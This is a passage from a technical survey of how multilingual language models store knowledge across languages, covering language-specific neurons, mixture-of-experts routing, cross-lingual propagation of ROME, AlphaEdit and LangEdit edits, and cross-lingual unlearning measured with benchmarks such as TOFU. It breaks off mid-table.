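Earlier work on English models had traced stored facts mainly to early feedforward blocks. In the multilingual models, late feedforward blocks also helped produce the answer. Fierro and colleagues therefore recommend that editing methods address both early and late blocks. Editing only the early blocks could leave a late, language-specific mechanism that still produces the old answer.

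### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models make sharing easier to observe because a small component called the router selects which experts process each token, and researchers can record its selections. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded them for four models, using the same passages in English and twelve other languages. Routing for the other languages differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers and least in the middle layers. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In OLMoE, which was trained almost entirely on English, it appeared only for languages the model could handle to some degree, such as French and Chinese.

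Models also tended to score higher on reading comprehension in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. The correlation between distance from English routing and reading comprehension was −0.80 or stronger in OLMoE and between −0.40 and −0.60 in GPT-OSS-20B. Bambara, which all four models handle very badly, had distinct routing throughout.

To test whether shared routing causes better performance, the team identified experts that are activated much more often on English mathematics problems than on general text. They then made the router favour those experts in the middle layers while the model solved problems in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4 to 78.0 percent in Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 68.9 to 71.5 percent in GPT-OSS-20B. Extending the change slightly beyond the middle layers made performance worse. The gains are small, but their dependence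 on depth is hard to explain unless the middle layers play a special role.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, removed experts instead. They called an expert exclusive to a language if the router used it heavily for that language and much less for the other languages. Blocking a language's exclusive experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B had these effects on its accuracy in mathematics, in percent:

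| Language | No experts blocked | Early layers blocked | Middle layers blocked | Late layers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.4 |

The effect is small in the middle layers, probably in part because there are fewer exclusive experts there to block. Swahili and Bengali depend on their own experts in the early and late layers, whereas German has few of its own and seems to rely on shared ones.

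English and Chinese had the most exclusive experts, although English had by far the fewest specific neurons in LLaMA-2. Training methods may explain the difference. Developers of mixture-of-experts models often penalize uneven expert use during training, and Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that this penalty spreads English tokens over many experts when most of the training text is English. Losing a few of them would then do little harm, as the table shows. Tokens in other languages tend to go to the same few experts in the last layers. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) measures this concentration with the entropy of the routing probabilities, much as LAPE does for neurons.

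### Reasons for caution

The overlap between masks is informative only when compared with the overlap expected by chance, which depends on how many weights the masks keep. By the formula above, random masks that keep 90 percent of the weights overlap by 82 percent, and those that keep 20 percent overlap by 11 percent. Real masks can also overlap because they all start from the same pretrained weights, and a weight that starts out tiny is likely to be pruned regardless of the language. Among Foroutan and colleagues' three tasks, overlap was highest for finding names, which had the shortest training, so the weights had the least time to move apart. Yet on that task, no subnetwork from another language performed as well as the target language's own. Overlap was lower on sentence inference, but the English and French subnetworks worked well for every other language.

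Which neurons are listed as language-specific depends on similar choices. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to them if its LAPE is low enough. A looser rule in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) counts every neuron that stays active throughout a language's sentences, which produces large sets with much overlap.

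The choice of languages also affects which neurons look language-specific, as *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) notes. If French were missing from the table of invented neurons, neuron C would have an entropy of zero and look specific to English. Mondal and colleagues tried a selection rule that avoids this problem, and in the same models it picked largely different neurons from those the entropy rule picked. If there were a clearly separate language module, two sound methods for finding it should agree more closely.

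Switching a neuron off can show that a model needs it to process a language, but not that the neuron does nothing else. Mondal and colleagues fixed the Chinese neurons of Llama 3.1 at their average activation on Chinese text. On a Chinese question-answering test, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 56 to 10 percent. Scores that give credit for partly correct answers fell less, from 77.5 to 62.8, and the same procedure in Hindi did no harm. Fixing the Chinese neurons should have been harmless if they only signalled that the text is Chinese, so some of them were evidently also involved in finding the answer.

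They also tested whether training language-specific neurons helps a skill transfer between languages. They trained Llama 3.1 on English examples of sentence inference, updating the attention layers along with the English neurons, the target language's neurons, or both. Accuracy in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu stayed within half a point of its level without the neuron training, and training randomly chosen neurons worked about as well. The attention layers may have learned the task on their own, leaving little for the neurons to add.

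Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, had more success with a different goal, improving a model's performance in underrepresented languages. For each of twelve languages, such as Maltese and Welsh, they trained only the neurons associated with that language, using ordinary text written in it. This changed 0.2 to 1 percent of the model's weights and improved performance in the target language more than training the whole model did. The average score on general tests was 63.0, compared with 63.1 for the original Llama-3.1-8B.

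The two results are compatible. Language-specific neurons seem useful for storing more Maltese but not for transferring a skill from English to Hindi. However, the general tests were in English, so they could not detect damage to a related language. Such damage is possible because some neurons were shared between languages, as with Slovak and Slovenian. Gurgurov and colleagues also computed LAPE over only the twelve target languages, so a neuron they classed as Maltese may also fire on English.

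### What this predicts for an intervention

Under the gradient approximation from the previous section, if an intervention changes only selected weights, the effect of a small English step on the Swahili loss is a sum over those weights alone. A neuron that hardly responds to Swahili text adds almost nothing to the Swahili gradient, so changing its weights should have little effect in Swahili. LAPE identifies such neurons imperfectly because it counts any activation at or below zero as inactive, while a neuron in a Llama model can have a small negative activation that still affects the output.

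If a developer removes Kamau's birthplace by changing late neurons specific to English, the model would stop answering "Mombasa" in English. Its middle layers would still connect Kamau with the city, so it should still give the right answer in Swahili. Side effects should also be mostly limited to English, but they could be considerable because the same neurons help choose words for many other English sentences.

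A change to the middle layers' representation of Kamau should affect both languages, and so should any damage to the representation of Pavel Orsini. An English retain set might then partly repair that damage in both. The effects could still be uneven across languages. If English is the default output, a change computed from English text may show up more strongly in English. A language with routing as unusual as Bambara's would probably receive less of both the intended change and the damage.

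The effects of editing the early layers are harder to predict because those layers depend so much on spelling. "Dorrit Kamau" is spelled the same in English and Swahili, so an edit to how the model processes that name could spread between those two languages but not to Hindi, which uses a different script.

These predictions apply best to knowledge edits, which change a chosen part of the network. Unlearning and safety tuning often change weights throughout the network, so they should produce a mixture of the predicted effects. A developer could try to confine the effects to one language by training only the weights in that language's mask, but this may backfire. When Choenni and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R this way, some subnetworks became less specialized and relied more on data in other languages.

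## Does a factual edit made in one language reach the others?

Edits made in English often carry over to languages that use the same script, but much less often to those that use other scripts. Most of the evidence comes from locate-then-edit methods, which compute the weight change with a formula rather than through many training steps. The same formula can be used to calculate how much of an English edit carries over when someone asks the question in Hindi.

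### How ROME writes a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats a feedforward block (also called an MLP layer) as a memory that looks up values by keys. The first half of the block turns a token's representation into a key, k, which is a list of the activations of thousands of neurons. The second half multiplies the key by a weight matrix W to get the value, v = Wk, which the block adds to the representation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a key has 14,336 entries and a value has 4,096.

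Suppose a developer wants to move Dorrit Kamau's birthplace from Mombasa to Turin. ROME takes the key at the last token of the name, where edits worked best in the original experiments, and averages it over several contexts. It then searches for a value v₁* that would make the model answer "Turin" if the block produced it. The difference between this value and the current one is the residual,

r₁ = v₁* − W k₁.

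The subscript 1 stands for the source language. The developer now needs a weight change ΔW that adds r₁ at this key, so that ΔW k₁ = r₁, and otherwise changes as little as possible. To measure the disturbance, ROME takes keys from a sample of ordinary text and averages the squared length of ΔW k over them. If C is the average of kkᵀ over the sample, the solution is

ΔW = r₁ k₁ᵀC⁻¹ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

Multiplying this by k₁ gives r₁, as required. The factor C⁻¹ shifts the update towards directions that ordinary text seldom uses, so it disturbs other outputs less.

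*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended the approach to thousands of facts at once. Its method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and balances fitting the new facts against preserving a sample of old ones, rather than fitting every new fact exactly. *AlphaEdit* (2024) added a projection that removes the parts of the update that would affect directions used heavily by existing keys.

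### What arrives in another language

The Swahili question about Kamau produces a somewhat different key, k₂. The edited block multiplies it by W + ΔW, which gives

(W + ΔW) k₂ = W k₂ + p r₁, where p = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

The change on the Swahili question is therefore p times the change on the English question, so all of it carries over when p is 1 and none when p is 0.

This number can be low even when the two keys are very similar. Suppose keys had two entries, and C, computed from ordinary text, were a diagonal matrix with 100 and 1 on the diagonal. If the English key were (10, 1) and the Swahili key (10, −1), their cosine would be 0.98, but k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ would be 1 − 1 = 0, so none of the edit would reach the Swahili key. The keys match in the first entry, but so many other keys use that entry that ROME puts little of the update there.

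*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* derives this result and measures p for edits made in English. In Llama-3.1-8B, p peaked at about 0.4 for German, near layer 12 of 32. For Hindi and Urdu, it stayed below 0.08 in every layer.

Even a change that arrives in full may be the wrong one, because r₁ is the change that English needs. Let r₂ be the residual that ROME would compute for an edit made directly in the other language. The shortfall is then r₂ − p r₁. To see what it consists of, split r₂ into a part along r₁ and a part at right angles to it, r₂ = γr₁ + r₂⊥. The shortfall becomes (γ − p)r₁ + r₂⊥, and by Pythagoras's theorem

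‖r₂ − p r₁‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − p)² + ‖r₂⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖².

Adding exactly the right multiple of r₁ cancels the first term but leaves the second unchanged, because r₁ has no component in the second term's direction.

For ROME edits at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, the averages give these values:

| English to | p | γ | Length of r₂⊥ relative to r₁ | (γ − p)² | Orthogonal part, squared | Squared gap | Squared gap with no edit |
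|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.470 | 0.913 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.231 | 0.901 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The last four columns are only illustrative, because squaring an average does not give the average of the squares. They suggest that an English edit closes about 15 percent of the squared gap in German and about 1 percent in Hindi. Even the ideal p would leave 0.83 of the squared gap in German.

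The choice of layer does not explain the large orthogonal part. When the researchers picked the best of seven layers separately for each of 82 facts, the part's relative length still averaged 0.77 to 0.80. They also tried to predict r₂ from r₁, but three kinds of statistical model each explained less than 4 percent of the variance in r₂ at layer 20.

However, much of the orthogonal part does not come from changing language. For 21 facts, the team compared an English prompt with an English paraphrase, and the relative length of the orthogonal part was already 0.72. It was 0.83 for German, 0.92 for Urdu, 0.94 for Hindi and 1.03 for Chinese. ROME's search also returns only one value that produces the right answer. Other values presumably do too, so an edit could succeed in Hindi without coming close to r₂. This may be why the gap predicts success poorly. Its rank correlation with the advantage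 of editing directly in the other language was only 0.11 to 0.22.

### How often the new answer wins

The same study tested English edits from CounterFact, a collection of edits that replace a true answer with a false one. It defines efficacy as the share of facts for which the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if the model would write something else. The study also reports the average change in the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The table converts this into a typical factor by which the edit multiplied the ratio.

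| Tested in | AlphaEdit: efficacy (%) | AlphaEdit: factor | ROME: efficacy (%) | ROME: factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0 | 2,600 | 50.8 | 1.3 |
| German | 89.6 | 100 | 72.6 | 1.5 |
| Hindi | 58.7 | 1.3 | 49.6 | 1.0 |
| Urdu | 54.1 | 1.2 | 46.7 | 1.0 |
| Chinese | 57.9 | 1.2 | 33.6 | 0.8 |

AlphaEdit's edits propagated well to German. The factors of 1.2 and 1.3 suggest that they had little effect in the other three languages, despite an efficacy of 54 to 59 percent. ROME had an efficacy of about 50 percent in Hindi while leaving the average ratio unchanged, so the model probably preferred the false answer for about half of the Hindi facts before any edit. That would not be surprising for facts it had never learned in Hindi.

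Oddly, ROME's English edits did better in German than in English. This also happened at layers 16 and 24, and the study does not explain why. A strong initial preference for the true answer in English would lower efficacy there, but the factor was also lower in English, so this can't be the whole explanation. The decomposition above thus describes ROME edits that barely worked in their own language. MEMIT did even worse, with an efficacy of 5 percent in English, so its low scores in other languages are weak evidence about propagation.

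Results from Gemma-3-4B, the other model in the study, are less clear. AlphaEdit's English edits on CounterFact moved the logarithm by 13.8 in English and by 6.1 to 12.6 in the other languages, so they spread strongly, even to Chinese. But on zsRE, a question-answering dataset, its English edits had almost no effect even in English. The near-confinement seen in Llama may therefore not hold for every model.

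### Making the keys more alike

If low p were the main obstacle, bringing the keys of different languages closer together should help. The researchers fine-tuned layers 16 to 25 of Llama-3.1-8B so that the activations for a fact's subject became similar in two languages and different from those for other facts. They also kept training the model on Wikipedia text to preserve its general abilities. They then repeated the ROME edits in English.

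| Tested in | p, before and after | Efficacy (%), before and after | Factor, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 → 0.858 | 72.6 → 61.2 | 1.5 → 3.3 |
| Hindi | 0.025 → 0.618 | 49.6 → 50.2 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Urdu | 0.015 → 0.517 | 46.7 → 59.2 | 1.0 → 1.1 |
| Chinese | 0.086 → 0.579 | 33.6 → 39.5 | 0.8 → 0.9 |

The value of p rose steeply in all four languages, but efficacy rose in two, fell in German and hardly moved in Hindi. The factors improved clearly in German but hardly at all in the other three languages. Fine-tuning may have changed which answers the model preferred before the edit, which would affect efficacy. The 12-point increase in efficacy in Urdu is hard to attribute to edits that raised the ratio by about 6 percent.

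The decomposition shows that p had risen too far. It ended above γ in every language, so more of the English change carried over than the other language needed, while the orthogonal part stayed about as large as before. Accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, also fell by 4 to 8 points in every language, from only 42 to 50 percent before the change. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* concludes that similar keys are necessary for propagation but not sufficient. The evidence that they are not sufficient is good, at least for Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

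### Script and consistent answers

*CLM-Bench* tests whether edits carry over between Chinese and English. It uses 1,010 facts on subjects such as literature and history, written first in Chinese and then translated into English. After MEMIT made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in Chinese, the model scored 63 percent on the new answers in Chinese and 20 percent in English. After 1,000 edits in English, it scored 75 percent in English and 44 percent in Chinese.

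The 44 percent score does not show that English edits partly reached Chinese. It counts matching tokens, so a wrong answer can earn some credit, and the benchmark gives no score for the unedited model. A related method, PMET, provides a rough baseline. It scored about 42 percent in Chinese and 20 percent in English regardless of which language the team had edited, so its edits probably failed and left the scores close to those of an unedited model. Compared with that baseline, MEMIT's edits did not carry over from either language to the other.

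The team also compared the weight changes themselves, in one layer of this model. Chinese and English edits had a cosine of 0.027 to 0.042, which means they were nearly at right angles. The researchers take this as a sign that models store multilingual knowledge in separate subspaces. But for single-fact edits of this kind, the cosine between two weight changes is a product:

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = cos(r₁, r₂) · cos(C⁻¹k₁, C⁻¹k₂).

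Cosines of 0.3 and 0.12 multiply to 0.036, so a near-zero result can occur even when the keys and the residuals are both somewhat similar. The neurons that changed most also overlapped more than chance would explain. Their overlap reached about 0.3 on the measure used for pruning masks in the previous section, while two random sets of 5 percent of the neurons would overlap by less than 0.03.

In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) compared propagation with consistency, the rate at which a model that knows a fact in one language also knows it in another. They collected about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and seven scripts. For each language, they took 500 facts that a model already answered correctly, edited the model to give a false answer for each, and checked whether the false answer appeared in the other languages. All the models had about 7 billion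 weights.

Edits propagated best between languages with the same script. In Mistral, a mainly English model, they reached other languages in the same script 38 percent of the time on average. BLOOM, a multilingual model, was the best of those tested at carrying edits across scripts, but it did so only 8 percent of the time. Its consistency between languages with different scripts was 36 percent. In most models, Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic had fairly consistent answers but little propagation. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction in one language will fix another just because their answers match.

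Further pretraining of Mistral in Hebrew and English made edits transfer between the two languages several times more often in both directions, but the rates were still low. English edits reached Hebrew 6 percent of the time, and Hebrew edits reached English 10 percent of the time.

Part of the script effect may come from spelling. A city's name is often identical in French and Italian, so an edit that makes the model more likely to produce that string could succeed in both languages without changing a shared record of the fact. In Japanese, the model would have to produce different tokens.

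Hindi and Urdu are a useful comparison because they are very similar in everyday speech but use different scripts. In the CounterFact tests on Llama-3.1-8B, ROME's Hindi edits moved the log ratio by 0.73 in Hindi but only 0.07 in Urdu. AlphaEdit's Hindi edits moved it by 0.82 in Hindi and 0.71 in Urdu, so edits can transfer between the two languages despite the different scripts. The study attributes much of the difference between languages to grammar, but with only four languages besides English, it can't separate the effect of grammar from that of script.

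### Why low propagation does not prove separate storage

An edit could fail to propagate even if the model kept one record of the fact for all its languages, so low propagation does not prove that each language has its own record. Changing a shared record should change the answer in every language, but an edit may not change the record. ROME adds a correction at a chosen layer, and *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* points out, citing *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), that the best layer for an edit need not be where the model stores the fact. A correction could override the answer to the English question while leaving a shared record intact.

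ROME chooses v₁* to make the model produce a particular English string, so the residual r₁ may include a push towards the English spelling as well as towards the city. This is plausible because Fierro and colleagues found that models look up the answer in a language-specific way.

Edits can also fail to propagate within one language. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that MEMIT must treat "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate edits. In the comparison of 21 facts, reversing an English sentence produced an orthogonal part of 0.83, the same as translating it into German. Some of the apparent barrier between languages is therefore a general sensitivity to phrasing. But the mismatch was larger for Hindi, Urdu and Chinese than for an English paraphrase, so changing the language does add to it.

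The formula for p is another reason for caution, because C⁻¹ steers the update away from heavily used directions, and a direction that represents the same person in many languages could well be one of them. The pattern across languages does not depend entirely on this formula, though. Ifergan and colleagues also edited by ordinary fine-tuning on a single example, and results from their three methods correlated at 0.87. But all three methods changed mainly the middle layers, and the researchers acknowledge that changes elsewhere in the network might spread differently, as gradient-based unlearning often does.

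### Do edits in several languages damage one another?

When propagation is poor, a developer can make each edit separately in every language. This multiplies the number of edits, and edits can interfere with each other even when they are all in one language. If MEMIT edits 50 facts in English, a question about one of them in another language receives a fraction of all 50 residuals. These fractions form a 50-by-50 matrix,

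A = K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹K₂,

where the columns of K₁ and K₂ are the keys for the 50 facts in the two languages. The diagonal entries are the intended effects. The other entries are leakage, such as a change meant for Pavel Orsini that reaches a Hindi question about Kamau.

*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* divides the overall size of the leakage by that of the intended effects. The ratio was 4 to 5 for German and 8 to 20 for Hindi and Urdu. There are 2,450 leakage entries and 50 intended ones, so the ratio would be √(2450/50) = 7 if all entries were equally large. A typical leakage entry in German was therefore about two thirds the size of an intended one. In Hindi and Urdu it was larger than an intended one, up to nearly three times the size. A Hindi question about Kamau would typically be affected more by the edit meant for any one other author than by the edit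 meant for Kamau.

A later edit can also undo an earlier one. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LangEdit to prevent this. LangEdit makes 100 edits at a time, in any language, and keeps a running average of kkᵀ over the keys k of all earlier edits and of a sample of facts from Wikipedia. Before each new batch, it finds the null space, which is the set of directions that none of these keys use. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning this space, the matrix P = UUᵀ keeps the part of a key that lies in the space and removes the rest.

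LangEdit then restricts the new update to the form ΔW P. For any earlier key k, Pk = 0, so ΔW P k = 0 and the earlier answer doesn't change. Among these updates, it chooses the one that best fits the new facts, with a penalty on large changes. It then adds the new keys to the running average before the next batch. In practice the null space is approximate, so the protection is also approximate. AlphaEdit uses a similar projection but computes it once, from general text. It protects earlier edits less strictly, through a penalty on changing their answers.

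Protecting earlier edits requires a larger update when the new key is similar to an earlier one. Suppose an earlier English key was (1, 0) and the German key for the next edit is (0.8, 0.6). The update can use only the second entry, so it must produce the whole German residual from the 0.6. This takes a change 1.67 times as large as an unrestricted one. If the German key were also (1, 0), LangEdit could not make the edit.

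Sun and colleagues tested the method with 400 facts in each of six languages (English, German, Dutch, Spanish, French and Chinese), or 2,400 edits in total. Their measure of success is stricter than the efficacy above, since the new answer must be the model's top prediction. The general score is an average over four multilingual tests, such as question answering. For Llama3-8B, the results in percent were:

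| | Edited facts | Unrelated facts | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 31.2 | 31.9 | 69.3 |
| MEMIT | 1.5 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 30.9 | 60.6 |
| LangEdit | 82.5 | 31.9 | 66.2 |

MEMIT left the model practically unusable. LangEdit scored only 2 points higher than AlphaEdit on the edited facts, but it did less than half as much damage to general abilities. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods scored within about a point of each other on all three measures, and neither lowered the model's general score. The damage therefore depends a good deal on the model as well as the method.

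To estimate how much of the damage comes from mixing languages, Sun and colleagues compared these models with separate copies of Llama3-8B that AlphaEdit had edited in one language each. The general score was 3 to 15 points lower with multilingual AlphaEdit than with the single-language copies, and 0.2 to 9 points lower with LangEdit. But each single-language copy received only a sixth as many edits, and large numbers of edits cause damage even in English alone. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied up to 2,000 successive MEMIT edits to GPT-J and found that accuracy on neighbouring facts steadily declined. A fairer comparison would make 2,400 edits in one language.

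Computing the updates for each language separately and then adding them worked badly. In Llama3-8B, accuracy on the edited facts was 45 percent and the general score fell to 14.5. This is a reason for caution about the near-right angles in *CLM-Bench*, where an edit made in Chinese and English together was almost exactly the sum of the two separate edits. Updates can add up neatly as matrices and still damage the model when applied together. In Mistral-7B, Chinese edits with MEMIT scored only 7 percent on the new Chinese answers, and adding the English edits did not change that.

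LangEdit's restriction did not stop edits from spreading to other languages. The team tested two groups, French and Spanish, and English, German and Dutch, by asking questions in a language they had left out of the edits. Accuracy rose from about 31 percent to between 56 and 59 percent, which is roughly half the average gain from editing all six languages directly. All five languages tested use the Latin script, so the test does not show whether edits would also spread between English and Chinese.

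Sun and colleagues also tried editing only in English and relying on machine translation for the other languages. Accuracy on the edited facts was lower, at 63 percent, but the general score was 75.5, higher than with any of the multilingual edits.

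## Does unlearning in one language remove the knowledge from the others?

Unlearning in one language usually weakens the same knowledge in others, but the size of the effect varies widely. In experiments where a model had learned each fact in every test language, the average drop in the other languages ranged from 13 percent of the drop in the language used for unlearning to nearly as large. Unlike knowledge edits, unlearning usually trains all the weights, which gives its effects more ways to spread.

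In an early study, *Cross-lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), Choi, Min and Choo showed that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others, which can leave sensitive information exposed in low-resource languages. In *Learn and Unlearn* (2025), Lu and Koehn found that false information introduced in one language spreads to others, and that unlearning it in English is not enough to remove it. Four studies from 2026 measured the effect more systematically, and at first their results seem to conflict.

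### Three training objectives

Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to question x. To unlearn Dorrit Kamau's birthplace, a developer wants to lower the probability of "Mombasa" given the question about where she was born. Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy CE, which is the average of −log π(y|x) over the training examples. Gradient difference reverses the sign for the forget set:

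L_GD = −CE(forget set) + λ · CE(retain set).

The constant λ sets how much weight the retain set gets. Without the retain term, the method is called gradient ascent. The forget term goes to minus infinity as the probability of the answer goes to zero, so training keeps lowering that probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer. A variant, GradDiff-KL, adds a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions.

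Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade. It compares the model with a frozen copy, π_ref, and minimizes the average over the forget set of

L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β).

This loss approaches zero as the answer becomes unlikely. Differentiating it with respect to log π gives the strength of the push, 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ = (π/π_ref)^β. The strength starts at 1, as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely than at the start. With β = 0.1, the answer has to become ten billion times less likely before the push weakens that much. Farashah and colleagues used β = 1, while Shao and colleagues tried 0.1 and 0.5 and added the retain term from gradient difference.

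Neither objective tells the model what to answer instead, so it may invent something. Xiang and colleagues trained their models to say "I don't know", using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The better answer, y⁺, is an admission of ignorance and the worse one, y⁻, is the true answer. The loss is the average of

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ),

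where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It falls when "I don't know" becomes more likely or "Mombasa" becomes less likely. Dropping the y⁺ term gives NPO, apart from a constant factor. Xiang and colleagues drew y⁺ from a pool of 100 phrasings so that the model would not simply memorize one sentence.

### The TOFU benchmark

Three of the four studies use translations of TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), an English benchmark that Maini, Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors, called the forget set. Because the authors are fictitious, the model should know nothing about them before fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore fine-tune a reference model on only the other authors, so that it never learns the forget set.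 Ideal unlearning would make the first model behave just like this reference.

TOFU's main score, forget quality, tests for such a match. For each question q in the forget set, it computes a truth ratio,

R = (average of P(â|q)^(1/|â|) over several wrong answers â) / P(ã|q)^(1/|ã|),

where ã is a paraphrase of the correct answer and |a| is the number of tokens in an answer. R is low when the model finds the correct answer much more likely than the wrong ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of R in the unlearned model with its distribution in the reference model. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, so a very small value means that the two models clearly differ.

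*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) instead describes forget quality as a comparison with the original model. This appears to be a mistake, because an untouched model would then score 1, but the paper's tables give untouched Llama 3 a score of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ in English. Their later paper, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), describes a comparison with the reference model, which fits the reported scores.

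Both papers count a p-value above 0.1 as successful forgetting. But a high p-value only means that the test found no clear difference from the reference, which is more likely with fewer questions. Untouched Llama 3 had a p-value of 0.001 with 40 questions and about 10⁻²¹ with 400. A tiny p-value doesn't prove that the model still knows the facts either, since a model that produces gibberish also differs from the reference.

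### Ten languages and two forgotten authors

Farashah and colleagues fine-tuned Aya-Expanse-8B on TOFU in all ten of their languages. They then unlearned two authors, or 1 percent of the data, in one language at a time. Their main measure was P(a|q)^(1/|a|), which is roughly the probability the model gives to each token of the correct answer. Averaging their published results over languages gives:

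| | Source language | Other nine languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| NPO | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| GradDiff-KL | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Reference model | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Farashah and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly affects the source language. This is a fair description of NPO, but GradDiff-KL more than halved the score in the other languages.

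The measure may also make the surviving knowledge look more usable than it is. If a model gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.94, it has a 29 percent chance of producing the exact answer (0.94²⁰). At 0.60 per token, the chance is about 0.004 percent. This calculation doesn't apply directly to the averages, because some answers probably survived intact while others disappeared. Still, a test of what the model writes would probably have shown more forgetting in the other languages.

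The three methods affected mostly the same language pairs, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.92 between their results. Forgetting spread somewhat more between languages with similar syntax (a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40), but syntactic similarity accounts for only 12 to 16 percent of the variation.

By contrast, after the model was trained in English to unlearn stereotypes, it chose stereotyped answers much less often in all ten languages. The questions were multiple choice with "Unknown" as an option, and the model may have learned a general habit of choosing it, which could carry over between languages more easily than the loss of a particular fact.

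### Learning the facts in one language

Xiang and colleagues translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They varied the languages used for learning the facts, unlearning them and testing the model. The forget set was again two authors. A separate model judged, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Its judgments agreed with those of human annotators 89 percent of the time. On the same sample, ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, agreed with the annotators only 62 to 68 percent of the time in the three languages checked.

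When Qwen2.5-7B learned the facts in a single language, it scored only 4 to 16 points in the others even before unlearning, so there was little knowledge in those languages to remove.

The knowledge may have been within reach despite the low scores. A model that had learned the facts in English scored 11 points on German questions. When Xiang and colleagues asked the same questions in German but told the model to answer in English, it scored 61 points more, so much of the difficulty was in producing a German answer.

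A better test of propagation is to unlearn in one language and then test in the language the model learned the facts in, where it scored 82 to 99 points before unlearning. The average drop was 13 points, but results varied widely. When a model had learned the facts in Chinese, its Chinese score did not drop after unlearning in any other language. A model that had learned them in Turkish fell from 99 to 44 in Turkish after unlearning in English, even though it had scored only 11 on the English questions. Unlearning in a language can therefore affect knowledge that the model can barely express in that language.

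Gemma2-9B shared what it learned more readily. After learning the facts in English, it scored 86 in German and 47 in Russian, so there was more for unlearning to remove. The table shows its scores before and after unlearning in English:

| Tested in | Facts learned in English only | Facts learned in all five languages |
|---|---|---|
| German | 86 → 13 | 97 → 27 |
| Russian | 47 → 7 | 97 → 58 |
| Turkish | 31 → 2 | 82 → 6 |
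| Chinese | 12 → 8 | 90 → 79 |

Unlearning in English removed 85 percent of the model's Russian knowledge when that knowledge had come entirely from English, but only 40 percent when the model had also learned the facts from Russian text. The difference was smaller in German and negligible in Turkish. These are single runs, but the Russian result suggests that learning a fact again in another language can give the model a partly separate way of producing it.

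This could matter for choosing a source language. A private person's details may appear online in only one language, unlike a famous person's, which appear in many. Unlearning in that one language might then remove most of what the model can say about the private person in the others. The result may not carry over to such cases, because models learn real facts mainly in pretraining, and Xiang and colleagues warn that facts learned this way may respond differently from those added by fine-tuning.

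### Forgetting more than a model that never learned the facts

Shao and colleagues found much wider propagation. Their benchmark, CLLPU, has 72,000 questions in ten languages about events and other topics that postdate the release of Llama 3.1. In the setting where forgetting should reach every language, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1,000 facts in all ten languages and then unlearned 500 of them in one. The table gives average scores on the forgotten facts for four of their six methods:

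| | ROUGE-L, source language | ROUGE-L, other languages | Exact match, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
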